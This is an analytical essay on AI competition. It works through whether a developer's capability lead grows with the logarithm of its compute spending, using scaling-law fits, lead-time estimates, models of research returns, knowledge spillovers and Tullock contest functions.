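# Diminishing returns to spending in AI competition, and whether a lead grows only with the logarithm of effort

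## The argument that a lead grows with the logarithm of spending

Companies and state projects that train AI models compete partly by outspending one another. Much of the money goes on computation, or "compute", which is the arithmetic that chips perform when a developer trains a model, runs experiments for the next one or answers users' requests. Budgets differ a good deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the computing capacity available to developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under a million, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, about 0.6 million.

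According to a common argument, capability grows with the logarithm of what a developer spends, so a developer's lead over a rival grows with the logarithm of the ratio between their budgets. If spending twice as much as the rival produces a certain lead, doubling that lead takes four times the rival's spending, and tripling it takes eight times. If the argument is right, a developer can stay fairly close to a much richer rival.

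The best-known statement of the premise comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In his essay *Three Observations* (February 2025), he first observes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he means chiefly training compute, data and inference compute, which is the compute a finished model uses while it works. He adds that developers can apparently spend any amount of money and get "continuous and predictable gains".

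Altman was writing about one model and its budget, and he did not discuss rivals. Other executives have drawn different conclusions about spending from the same premise. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if intelligence is the log of compute, "whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited "the log returns to scale" in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) to explain why a company might not put even more of its compute into training. Some simple algebra shows how both can be right.

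### The formula for the lead

Write R for the resources a developer spends and Q for the capability of the resulting model on some stated scale. Logarithmic returns mean that

Q = a + b ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm, a sets the starting level and b measures how strongly capability responds to spending. Each doubling of R adds the same fixed amount to Q. The forum post *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* turns the relation round: the cost of inputs is exponential in the quality of the output.

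Now take two developers with budgets R1 and R2 who work on the same curve, with the same a and the same b. Subtracting one capability from the other gives the lead:

Lead = Q1 − Q2 = b ln(R1/R2)

The starting level a cancels out, and the budgets affect the lead only through their ratio. Spending two billion dollars against a rival's one billion gives the same lead as spending two hundred billion against one hundred billion. Each doubling of the ratio adds b ln 2, or about 0.69b, to the lead. This result depends heavily on the assumption that both developers share the same curve. A developer with better researchers or better data has a higher a, so part of its lead doesn't come from spending.

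Amodei's point is about the slope of the curve, b/R. A developer that has already spent $10 billion gets a tenth as much from its next million dollars as a developer that has spent $1 billion. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it affects how much any one developer should want to spend.

The lead stays constant as long as the ratio between the budgets does, however far along the curve both developers have moved. Shared progress doesn't change this. If better chips and published algorithms make every dollar go three times as far, R1 and R2 both triple in effect and their ratio stays the same. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, reach the same conclusion from a conceptual model in which budgets are constant and every developer has equal access to efficiency gains. Falling costs let smaller developers train what only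 the largest could train before, which they call the access effect. But falling costs also raise what the largest budget can reach (the performance effect), so the biggest spender stays ahead.

The lead can even widen without limit if one developer keeps multiplying its budget faster than its rival. Suppose that two developers start level, and that one multiplies its budget by g1 each year and the other by g2. After t years the ratio of their budgets is (g1/g2)^t and the lead is b × t × ln(g1/g2), which grows by the same amount every year. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) estimates that investment in the largest training runs has multiplied by about 3.57 each year. A developer that kept up this pace against a rival with a flat budget would add 1.27b to its lead each year, despite diminishing returns. Nadella's big winner would have to be a developer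 that can keep multiplying its budget when others cannot.

Gundlach and colleagues themselves argue that the gap between such developers eventually closes. They get there by using a differently shaped curve.

### Logarithmic, power-law and bounded curves

Which curve applies depends heavily on what is measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score per model, called a capability index. For families of models that share a training recipe, it fits the score as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute. The slope (the b of the formula) averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models. At that slope, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to the score, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65).

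The same paper relates the score to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The horizon grows roughly exponentially with the score, as exp(3.69 × score). Together, the two fits imply that the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168). This is a power law, so each doubling of compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, about 1.5.

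Gundlach and colleagues measure something else, the error a language model makes in predicting text, which the field calls loss. Their law is

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the number of operations used in training. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The other term is the reducible loss, and it shrinks by about 10% with each doubling of C. Returns on this measure are bounded, because the best possible model still has a loss of 1.7. The last row of the table starts from 10^20 operations, roughly what they assume $1,000 buys, where the formula gives a loss of 2.55.

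| Curve | Measure | 2 times the compute | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Capability score, Ho and colleagues | +0.12 | +0.39 | +0.77 |
| Power law | Time horizon, from the same paper's fits | × 1.5 | × 4.2 | × 17 |
| Bounded | Loss, Gundlach and colleagues, from 2.55 with a floor of 1.7 | 2.46 | 2.29 | 2.12 |

The capability score and the time horizon give two descriptions of the same progress. One looks like slow, even steps and the other like rapid multiplication, and the only difference is a logarithm. In general, if an output Y follows a power law, Y = c × R^p, then

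ln Y = ln c + p ln R

which is the formula for logarithmic returns with p in the place of b. Any power law becomes a logarithmic return once someone takes the logarithm of the output. Researchers often do so for good reasons: *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for one, compares the logarithm of time horizon with the logarithm of training compute.

A claim that a lead grows with the logarithm of spending needs to specify the unit used to measure the lead. If a developer has ten times its rival's compute and the rival's model can handle one-hour tasks, the leader's model can handle tasks of about 4.2 hours. Later, after both have improved, the rival's model can handle ten-hour tasks and the leader's can handle 42-hour tasks. The lead on the capability score is 0.39 at both dates, but the lead in task length has grown from 3.2 hours to 32. Altman's observation also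 lacks a unit for "intelligence", and the scaling laws he relies on usually describe loss.

On a bounded curve, the lead depends on the rival's level of spending as well as the spending ratio. Under the loss formula, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 0.26 over a rival at 10^20 operations, but only 0.03 over a rival at 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues use this effect to argue that a developer with a modest fixed budget ends up nearly level. Test scores are also bounded, because nobody can score more than 100%. OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, reproduced in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, show accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rising smoothly as compute increases on a logarithmic axis. That rise has to stop at 100%, and once two developers both score that, the contest cannot show which one is ahead.

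Some ceilings are in the task itself. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further spending could improve them only slightly. Smaller developers can catch up when the task has a ceiling, whereas a ceiling in the test only makes them appear to have caught up.

### From a spending ratio to lead time

Points on a capability score mean little to most people. Months are easier to judge, and there is a simple way to get them. Lead time is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. To get there the follower must bring its effective compute (the computation it uses, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data) up to the leader's present level. If its effective compute multiplies by G each year, the wait in years is

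Lead time = ln(R1/R2) / ln G

The conversion does not use the response b. It works for the logarithmic curve, the power law and the bounded curve, provided that models always improve as effective compute increases and that both developers are on the same curve. A lead can therefore be tiny when measured in loss and still be ten months long.

We can estimate G from figures in Gundlach and colleagues. They take the compute in the largest training runs to grow by a factor of 5 a year, made up of 1.4 from cheaper hardware and 3.57 from investment, and they take better algorithms to multiply the effect of that compute by 2.8 a year. Together these give growth by a factor of 14 a year. At that rate, doubling the spending ratio adds about 3 months to the lead, while a tenfold ratio gives a lead of a little over 10 months and a hundredfold ratio about 21. These leads are calculated from past trends,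 and nobody has observed them between actual developers.

Most of the inputs remain close to the older figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still estimates that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), with training costs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49. The algorithmic factor is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 a year. Ho and colleagues have a central estimate of 6, but the figure ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama family is used to estimate the slope. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, multiply 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms and round the result down to 10, which they call conservative.

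| Yearly growth of the follower's effective compute | Twice the spending | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 times (flat budget; only hardware and algorithms improve) | 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 10 times (Genewein and colleagues) | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 14 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.2 months | 10.5 months | 21 months |
| 30 times (compute 5 times, algorithms 6 times) | 2.4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

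The answer depends on the logarithm of the growth factor, so a threefold disagreement about that factor changes the answer by less than a third. The answer can also be checked without estimating algorithmic progress. On Ho and colleagues' score, the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, and ten times the compute adds 0.39 points, so a tenfold ratio equals a little over 8 months of progress at the frontier. The lowest and highest of their three Llama slopes give 6 and 10 months.

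The flat-budget row matters more than the disagreement over algorithms. A follower whose budget has stopped growing must rely on cheaper chips and better methods to reach the leader's present level, which roughly doubles every lead time. An industry-wide slowdown would also lengthen lead times. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, half the factor for training compute. If growth in training compute slowed to that pace while algorithms kept improving by a factor of 2.8 a year, a tenfold ratio would correspond to a lead of 14 months, although the lead in capability would be no larger than before.

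Algorithmic progress may also differ between developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many measured gains may come from the growth of compute itself, since some innovations help more at larger scale, and that the yearly rate of progress depends heavily on which model serves as the reference. A small developer might therefore get less than the full factor from a published method, in which case its lag would be longer than the formula gives.

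At growth of 14 times a year, OpenAI's 2.8-to-1 advantage over SpaceXAI in Epoch AI's chip estimates converts to a lead of a bit under 5 months, and its advantage over Anthropic to a lead of less than 2 months. These figures are rough because the chip estimates have wide error ranges and include chips used to serve users, a task that Epoch AI estimates took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

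### Capability, lead and reward

The dispute over whether a lead grows only with the logarithm of spending conflates three questions that need different evidence. One is how capability grows with spending. Genewein and colleagues leave this question open, saying that exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between. To answer it for a particular measure of capability, researchers have to vary compute while holding the training recipe fixed.

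How a lead grows with spending depends on whether the follower's spending keeps pace, whether the follower gets the same algorithms and whether the measure has a ceiling. Two people can therefore agree on how capability grows with spending and still disagree about the lead, if one assumes a constant ratio between the two budgets and the other assumes a ratio that doubles every year.

The formula does not measure how much a lead is worth. Altman's third observation in *Three Observations* is that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and he therefore sees no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon. Pilz and colleagues point to contests in which value comes only from beating an opponent, such as algorithmic trading, where being slightly faster can be enough to take the profit. A developer could accept that doubling its budget adds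 three months to its lead, and still double it if those three months decide who gets the business.

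## Theoretical models of returns to research

Altman presents the logarithm as an observation and does not derive it. Several models of research, none specific to AI, produce logarithmic returns from simple assumptions, but small changes to those assumptions produce power laws or ceilings instead. One model assumes that the difficulty of a problem is unknown, another that only the best trial in a search counts, and a third that new ideas get harder to find.

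### One problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how many resources it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or settle the Goldbach conjecture, a famous open question about prime numbers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Global Priorities Project in Oxford, used both examples in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). In his model, every problem has a difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it. A project produces nothing until it has spent D, at which point it has the complete solution.

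He then assumes that D is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. Drawn on a logarithmic scale, this belief is a flat box. The chance that a project has succeeded by the time it has spent R is the share of the box that lies below R:

P = ln(R/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose the difficulty lies between $1 million and $1 billion. The range spans three factors of ten, so each tenfold increase in spending adds one third to the chance of success. A project that spends $10 million has one chance in three, $100 million gives it two in three, and $1 billion makes success certain. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. The next million dollars adds 1.4 points for a project that plans to spend $10 million, but 0.14 points for one that plans to spend $100 million.

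The logarithm comes entirely from the belief about D. Cotton-Barratt defends the flat box as a rough approximation for people who are very unsure, which he defines as putting no more than about 30% of the probability in any tenfold range. (The example, at 33%, is just over this limit.) He admits that the box is never exactly right, and describes two situations in which it is badly wrong. A task may include a routine part that always takes 1,000 units, so that no project can succeed before then and many may succeed soon after. Or someone may already know a slow, reliable method that takes 100,000 units, which puts a spike in the distribution at that point. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution. If that is in doubt, he would multiply the result by the probability that it does.

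A mistake about the upper limit changes the result much less. If the true limit is $10 billion and not $1 billion, each tenfold increase adds a quarter instead of a third. Cotton-Barratt explains in a follow-up post that the limit enters the formula only through its logarithm, so a bad guess rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten.

If a project has spent $100 million without success, D must lie between $100 million and $1 billion, and the chance that the next doubling of spending solves the problem is 30%, up from 10% at the start. Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who had no idea of the scale of the problem. After a failed attempt, that person should assign D a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds a given amount falls as a power of that amount. As long as the project keeps failing, each further doubling then has the same chance of success as the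 one before.

Cotton-Barratt does not discuss rivals here, but his formula can also be used to calculate one developer's lead over another. Suppose two developers work on the same problem, with the same D, and spend R1 and R2, where R1 is larger. Only the one that spends more has the solution if D lies between R2 and R1, which has probability ln(R1/R2) / ln(y/x). This has the same form as the formula for the lead in capability. In the example, a developer that spends twice as much as its rival has a 10% chance of being alone with the solution, and one that spends ten times as much has a 33% chance, provided both budgets fall within the range. But this lead is all or nothing, and with a twofold advantage there is a 90% chance that both developers have the solution or neither does.

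### A field of many unlike problems

For a single problem, the logarithm describes only the return people should expect before they start, since the actual return is zero until the problem is solved and then comes all at once. In a companion post on the theory, Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many different problems, the actual returns can be logarithmic too. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average no more valuable than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

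Imagine a field with ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, they spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each batch costs ten times as much as the one before and brings the same benefit.

Real researchers do not know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considers other ways of choosing. Researchers who knew everything would take the problems with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, which also gives roughly logarithmic returns over a central range. Researchers who knew nothing would divide their effort equally among all open problems. He simulated that case with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, an extra unit of effort should achieve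 half as much after 2,000 units as after 1,000, but in the simulation it achieved about 70% as much. With 200 problems, which cover a much wider range of difficulty, the figure was 53%. He suspects that the discrepancy is mostly an artefact of researchers concentrating on a shrinking list of problems, since in most real fields the list grows.

Cotton-Barratt named the regularity in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), where he also compared it with figures on drug approvals and other series. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred a similar law from data on scientific discoveries. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than the law implies while a field is young, and lower when it is nearly exhausted. This makes sense if most problems are of middling difficulty, because each tenfold increase in effort would at first solve more problems than the last one did, and later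 fewer.

*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a model in which logarithmic growth is the boundary between growth as a power of spending and growth toward a ceiling. The model ranks all the ways of spending money by their benefit per dollar, and assumes that the amount one can spend at a benefit per dollar above q is proportional to q^(−α). If a funder takes the best opportunities first, the benefit of the next dollar after spending E is proportional to E^(−1/α). The total benefit then grows as the logarithm of spending if α is 1, grows as the square root if α is 2, and approaches a ceiling if α is one half. These are the three curves of the previous section.

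Choosing a value for α is hard. According to the post, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell's returns with total benefit growing as spending to the power 0.625, and elsewhere described returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default. In reply to the post, Cotton-Barratt said he still preferred his own assumption for the difficulty of important breakthroughs. But he thought a Pareto distribution might suit research funding opportunities, since a funder can always find plenty of mediocre research to pay for.

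### Research as a search for the best trial

Much research consists of trying many versions of something and keeping the best. Evenson and Kislev (1976) modeled this in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* after studying sugarcane breeders, who test thousands of seedlings to find one commercial variety. In their model, each trial is a random draw from a distribution of possible results, and only the highest of N draws matters. They show that each extra trial adds something on average, but less than the trial before it, and that how much less depends on the distribution.

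They work through the exponential distribution, in which high values become steadily rarer: each further step up cuts the number of draws that reach it by the same fraction. If the average draw is m, the expected best of N draws is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

The Nth trial has one chance in N of being the best so far. If results follow an exponential distribution with mean m, a trial that beats the record beats it by m on average, however high the record is. The Nth trial therefore adds m/N to the expected best, which after N trials equals m(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N). For large N the sum in parentheses is close to ln N + 0.58, so the expected best grows with the logarithm of the number of trials.

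| Distribution of results | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Growth for large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | stops at 1 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 | as √(ln N) |
| Exponential, in multiples of the mean | 5.19 | 7.49 | 9.79 | as ln N |
| Pareto with exponent 2, in multiples of the minimum | 17.7 | 56.1 | 177 | as √N |

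Only the exponential row gives the lead formula directly. A developer that runs N1 trials against a rival's N2 has an expected lead of m ln(N1/N2), so a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 2.3m however many trials the rival runs. With normal draws, the lead from a tenfold advantage shrinks as both developers run more trials, from 0.73 standard deviations over a rival with 100 trials to 0.61 over a rival with 1,000. With Pareto draws, the same advantage always makes the leader's best result about 3.2 times the rival's, and the absolute difference grows without limit as both run more trials. The logarithm of a Pareto draw is an exponential draw (above its minimum), so here too, measuring results on a log scale turns a power law into a logarithmic return.

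Luck can hide a lead of this kind. If two developers each run N trials whose results are exponentially distributed with mean m, the better of their two best results is the best of 2N trials. On average, it is m ln 2 above the expected best of N trials, and the other developer's best result is m ln 2 below. The average gap between the two developers is therefore 2m ln 2, or about 1.4m, which is also the expected lead of a developer with four times its rival's trials. Luck matters less for a product that depends on many separate discoveries, because good and bad draws tend to cancel out.

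### What anyone can know about the tail

All of this depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which describes how rare the best results are. A developer that has run 100 trials and is considering another 900 can expect its best result to improve by 44% if results follow an exponential distribution, but to more than triple if they follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know how results are distributed above its current best, where it has no observations.

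*Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, proves that after a large number N of trials from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next trial beats the record is about 1 in N. For a known number of trials, the frequency of new records therefore gives no information about the distribution's tail. Experience helps little in estimating the tail because only the size of the records is informative, and records are rare, with about five in 100 trials and between seven and eight in 1,000.

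Economists have tried to infer the tail for whole economies instead. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) starts from the puzzle that US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), showed that a search model fits these facts if the distribution is Pareto. New records then become rarer per researcher, but each one improves on the last by a constant percentage on average. If the distribution were exponential, the same growth in research would have raised productivity by a constant amount each year, and the growth rate would have fallen towards zero.

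Jones used later data and, unlike Kortum, favors a thin tail, in which each new idea is a small improvement and steady growth needs ever more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model, but by 2019 the patent office was granting 390,000 a year, including those to foreigners. Other economists' measure of breakthrough patents, based on patent texts, rose more than twentyfold over a century. Under Kortum's assumptions, the rise in patents should have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, and it did not. Jones concedes that none of the measures is perfect, and changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. Kortum and Jones thus inferred different tails for the same economy, and there is no reason to expect a clearer answer for AI research.

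Jones also shows that returns can be linear instead of logarithmic when one counts a different input. Ideas are often combinations of older ideas, as recipes are combinations of ingredients. With N ingredients, each either in or out, there are 2^N possible recipes. If the quality of each recipe is an exponential draw with mean 1, the expected quality of the best one grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore roughly linearly with the number of ingredients. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and an expected best of 7.5, while twenty give about a million recipes and an expected best of 14.4.

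Returns are linear only if researchers can find the best of a million recipes without spending a thousand times as long on it. Jones thinks they might, because they can dismiss hopeless combinations at once (his example, from the economist George Akerlof, is chicken ice cream) and spend their time on the promising ones. Returns would still be logarithmic for an AI developer that pays for a full training run to test each combination.

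The distribution can also change, and Evenson and Kislev treat basic research as work that shifts it. Their history of sugarcane breeding shows how large the effect can be. A breeding station in Barbados released ten important varieties from random crosses between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began choosing parent plants for the traits it wanted, and within ten years the new programme had produced 14 commercially important varieties. The breeders tested about 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine, compared with 13,000 per success in the old programme during the same decade.

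Both programmes thus had diminishing returns, but the change of method outweighed them. In the previous section's notation, the breeders raised the starting level, a, which a larger budget for seedlings could not have done.

### The equation in which ideas get harder to find

Growth economists usually leave out the individual trials and write one equation for the level of technology, A. In the form that Jones introduced in 1995, new technology appears at the rate

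dA/dt = α × R^λ × A^φ

where R is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much researchers get in each other's way. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if the main effect of earlier discoveries is that the easy ones are gone. Jones assumes that φ is below 1, which means that a constant research effort produces a falling rate of growth. Ideas get harder to find in this sense even when φ is positive.

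The two exponents combine into a single returns parameter:

r = λ / (1 − φ)

If a developer always spends m times as much on research as its rival, and each relies only on its own discoveries, its A will be m^r times its rival's once both have come far enough for their starting points not to matter. Dividing the equation by A^φ and adding up over time shows that A^(1−φ) is then proportional to the accumulated total of R^λ. Spending m times as much multiplies that total by m^λ, and therefore multiplies A by m^(λ/(1−φ)), which is m^r.

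This is a power law, in which each doubling of spending brings r doublings of technology. In logarithms,

Lead in ln A = r × ln m

which is the formula for the lead with r in place of b. If λ is 1 and φ is 0, r is 1 and ten times the spending gives ten times the technology. If φ is −1 instead, r is one half and the same advantage gives 3.2 times the technology; if φ is one half, r is 2 and it gives a hundred times. The lead in A can therefore be very large or quite modest, but the lead in ln A is logarithmic in each case. The equation builds this in by using powers of R and A, and so it cannot serve as independent evidence that returns are logarithmic.

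In the long run, technology grows r times as fast as research effort, so r can be estimated from their growth rates. Kortum's sixfold increase in research effort over four decades is about 4.5% a year. If productivity had grown by 1.5% a year and research had caused all of that growth, r would be one third. But research probably caused only part of it. When Kortum set his model to match statistical estimates of how research affects productivity, industrial research explained only 10 to 20% of the growth, which would make r much lower. An economy-wide value of r would also be a poor guide to AI, since φ can differ between fields.

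Kortum's search model gives the same power law. If the draws are Pareto with exponent β, the expected best draw grows as N^(1/β), so r equals 1/β if the number of trials, N, is proportional to effort. The Pareto row in the table corresponds to an r of one half. Whether r is above or below 1 would matter much more if AI systems did the research, because R would then grow with A.

### Rivals that learn from each other

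The calculations so far assume that each developer learns only from its own work. Kortum also left knowledge spillovers out of his model, but he says he did this for simplicity, not because he thought them unimportant. Spillovers can have a large effect on a lead. Suppose a leader runs 1,000 exponential trials and a follower runs 100. If both keep their results secret, the leader's expected best is 7.49 times the mean and the follower's is 5.19 times. If both publish, each can use the best of all 1,100 trials, which has an expected value of 7.58 times the mean. Publishing raises the follower's result by 2.39 and the leader's by only 0.10, which eliminates the lead. If only the leader publishes, the follower ends up slightly ahead.

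In practice a follower learns of some results late and of others never. Evenson and Kislev treat a case that comes closer to this, in which basic science improves at a steady pace and a research team runs the same number of trials each year. Eventually the team's technology improves exactly as fast as the basic science, and its budget affects only how far its technology is ahead of the science. If two developers draw on the same published science and run n1 and n2 trials a year, and the science moves slowly compared with the spread of results, Evenson and Kislev's equation implies a constant lead of about m ln(n1/n2). A developer can therefore keep a logarithmic lead indefinitely, as long as the results of its own trials stay private.

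Secrecy also wastes effort, because rivals who cannot see each other's work repeat it. Fershtman and Rubinstein (1997) analysed two players who search a row of boxes for one prize, which goes to whoever finds it first. In equilibrium, both open the same number of boxes, in random order. If each opens half of the boxes, together they open only three quarters of them on average, whereas they would open all of them if they divided the row between them.

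A single developer's trials also overlap with each other, since many experiments are small variations on the same idea. If ten related trials are equivalent to one independent trial, a developer with 1,000 trials can expect a result as good as the best of 100 independent ones. With exponential draws, this lowers its expected result by 2.3m, but the lead stays the same if the rival's trials overlap to the same degree. If overlap increases with the number of trials, as it does when λ is below 1, the richer developer loses more and the lead shrinks.

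Secrecy about methods adds to the lead that a language model developer gets from compute. Let effective compute be compute multiplied by A, a factor that rises as methods improve, and suppose that capability grows as b times the logarithm of effective compute. A developer that spends m times as much as its rival has m times the compute. If both publish all their methods, they have the same A and the lead is b ln m. If neither publishes anything, the richer developer's A is also m^r times its rival's, and the lead is b(1 + r) ln m. If r is 1, complete secrecy would double the lead at every spending ratio.

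## Theoretical models of contests and of what rivals spend

If each doubling of the spending ratio adds only the same small amount to a lead, whether rivals still try to outspend each other depends on how the market rewards a lead. In some markets, customers pay a little more for a slightly better model, so income rises with the size of the lead. In others, whoever is first or best takes nearly everything, and the size of the lead hardly matters. Economists call this second kind of rivalry a contest.

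### The contest function

A contest function is a formula that turns rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning. The most widely used one is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who developed it to study companies that spend money competing for government favours. For two developers it is

p1 = R1^k / (R1^k + R2^k)

where p1 is the first developer's chance of winning and R1 and R2 are the two budgets. The exponent k is the decisiveness of the contest. If k is 1, each developer's chance equals its share of the total spending, so one that spends twice as much as its rival wins two times in three. Dividing p1 by p2 gives the odds of winning, which are (R1/R2)^k. In logarithms,

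ln(p1/p2) = k ln(R1/R2)

This has the same form as the formula for the lead, with the log-odds of winning in place of capability and k in place of b. A developer whose lead grows only with the logarithm of spending can therefore still win nearly every time. If k is 1, a developer that spends ten times as much as its rival has ten-to-one odds of winning.

*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the function to simulate fights over resources. It calls contests with a k of 1 or more "rich-rewarding" and those with a k below 1 "poor-rewarding". The function also works for prizes that rivals divide. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends it for market competition with partial rewards, where p1 is the first developer's share of the market rather than its chance of taking all of it. The expected income is the same either way.

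### How a small lead can win most of the time

The search model of the previous section leads directly to Tullock's formula. Suppose that one developer runs N1 independent trials and its rival runs N2, all with results from the same continuous distribution. Each of the N1 + N2 trials is equally likely to be the best. The chance that the best one belongs to the first developer is therefore

N1 / (N1 + N2)

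which is the contest function with a k of 1. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, analysed research tournaments of this kind, in which a sponsor rewards the best innovation.

The proof uses only the ranking of the trials, so the odds of winning don't depend on the shape of the distribution. A developer with 1,000 trials has ten-to-one odds of beating a rival with 100, whether its expected lead is tiny, as with uniform draws, or large, as with Pareto draws. Whether returns are logarithmic, power-law or bounded therefore greatly affects the size of a lead but not the odds of winning.

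If each developer's chance of making a discovery in a given week is proportional to its spending, its chance of winning the race to that discovery is again its share of total spending. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, showed that, under suitable conditions, research tournaments and patent races are the same game as Tullock's contest.

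Decisiveness differs from 1 when the assumptions change. If researchers duplicate each other's work, so that the number of truly independent trials grows only as spending to the power λ, then k equals λ. Luck matters too. Suppose that a developer's result is b ln R plus a random amount, and that this random amount follows a Gumbel distribution (the lopsided bell curve that describes the best of many exponential draws) with scale s. Then the odds that the first developer has the better result are (R1/R2)^(b/s), and

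k = b/s

Decisiveness, k, is thus the response of capability to spending, b, divided by the size of luck, s. For the best of many exponential draws, b and s both equal the mean m, so k is 1, as before. Halving the luck doubles k. Changing the units of capability multiplies b and s by the same number and does not change k, so a small b on some capability score is not evidence that spending has little effect on who wins. For game-playing programs, researchers can measure k directly from match results.

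Without luck, k becomes infinite. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty, for example, the expected return to spending is logarithmic, but two developers working on the same problem need the same amount of resources to solve it. The one that spends faster therefore always finishes first, even if it is only 1% faster. Logarithmic returns are thus compatible with any level of decisiveness from zero upwards.

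### Paying for the lead and paying for the winner

Suppose first that a market pays V for each point of lead on the capability score, and that a developer that falls behind loses money at the same rate. The payoff of the first developer is

bV ln(R1/R2) − R1

The next dollar of spending adds bV/R1 to its income. The developer should keep spending until this has fallen to one dollar, which happens at

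R1 = bV

The developer's spending does not depend on its rival's budget. If V is $100 million and b is 0.168, the average slope that Ho and colleagues found for Llama models, the developer spends $16.8 million whether its rival spends $1 million or $1 billion. Spending another $16.8 million would bring in only $11.6 million more. Diminishing returns restrain spending here, and if b were half as large, each developer would spend half as much. The spending is still wasteful for the developers, because if both spend $16.8 million, neither has a lead, and each would be better off if both had spent half as much.

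Now suppose that the market pays V to the winner and nothing to the loser. The payoff is p1V − R1, and in Tullock's formula a dollar of extra spending raises p1 by k × p1 × (1 − p1) / R1. The best budget satisfies

R1 = kV × p1(1 − p1)

Two equal developers each win half the time, so each spends kV/4. If k is 1 and the prize V is $100 million, each spends $25 million, and together they spend half the value of the prize. If the prize were $1 trillion, each would spend $250 billion.

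The rival's budget matters because of the factor p1(1 − p1), which is largest when the two developers are level and shrinks towards zero when either is far ahead. With a k of 1 and a prize of $100 million, the best reply to a rival that spends $4 million is to spend $16 million, which wins four times in five. The best reply peaks at $25 million, against a rival that spends the same amount. It falls back to $16 million against a rival that spends $64 million, and against one that spends $100 million the developer should spend nothing.

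| Decisiveness k | Chance of winning with twice the rival's spending | With 10 times | Spending by each of two equal developers, V = 100 | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | 50 | 0 |
| Infinite (higher spender always wins) | 100% | 100% | 50 on average | 0 on average |

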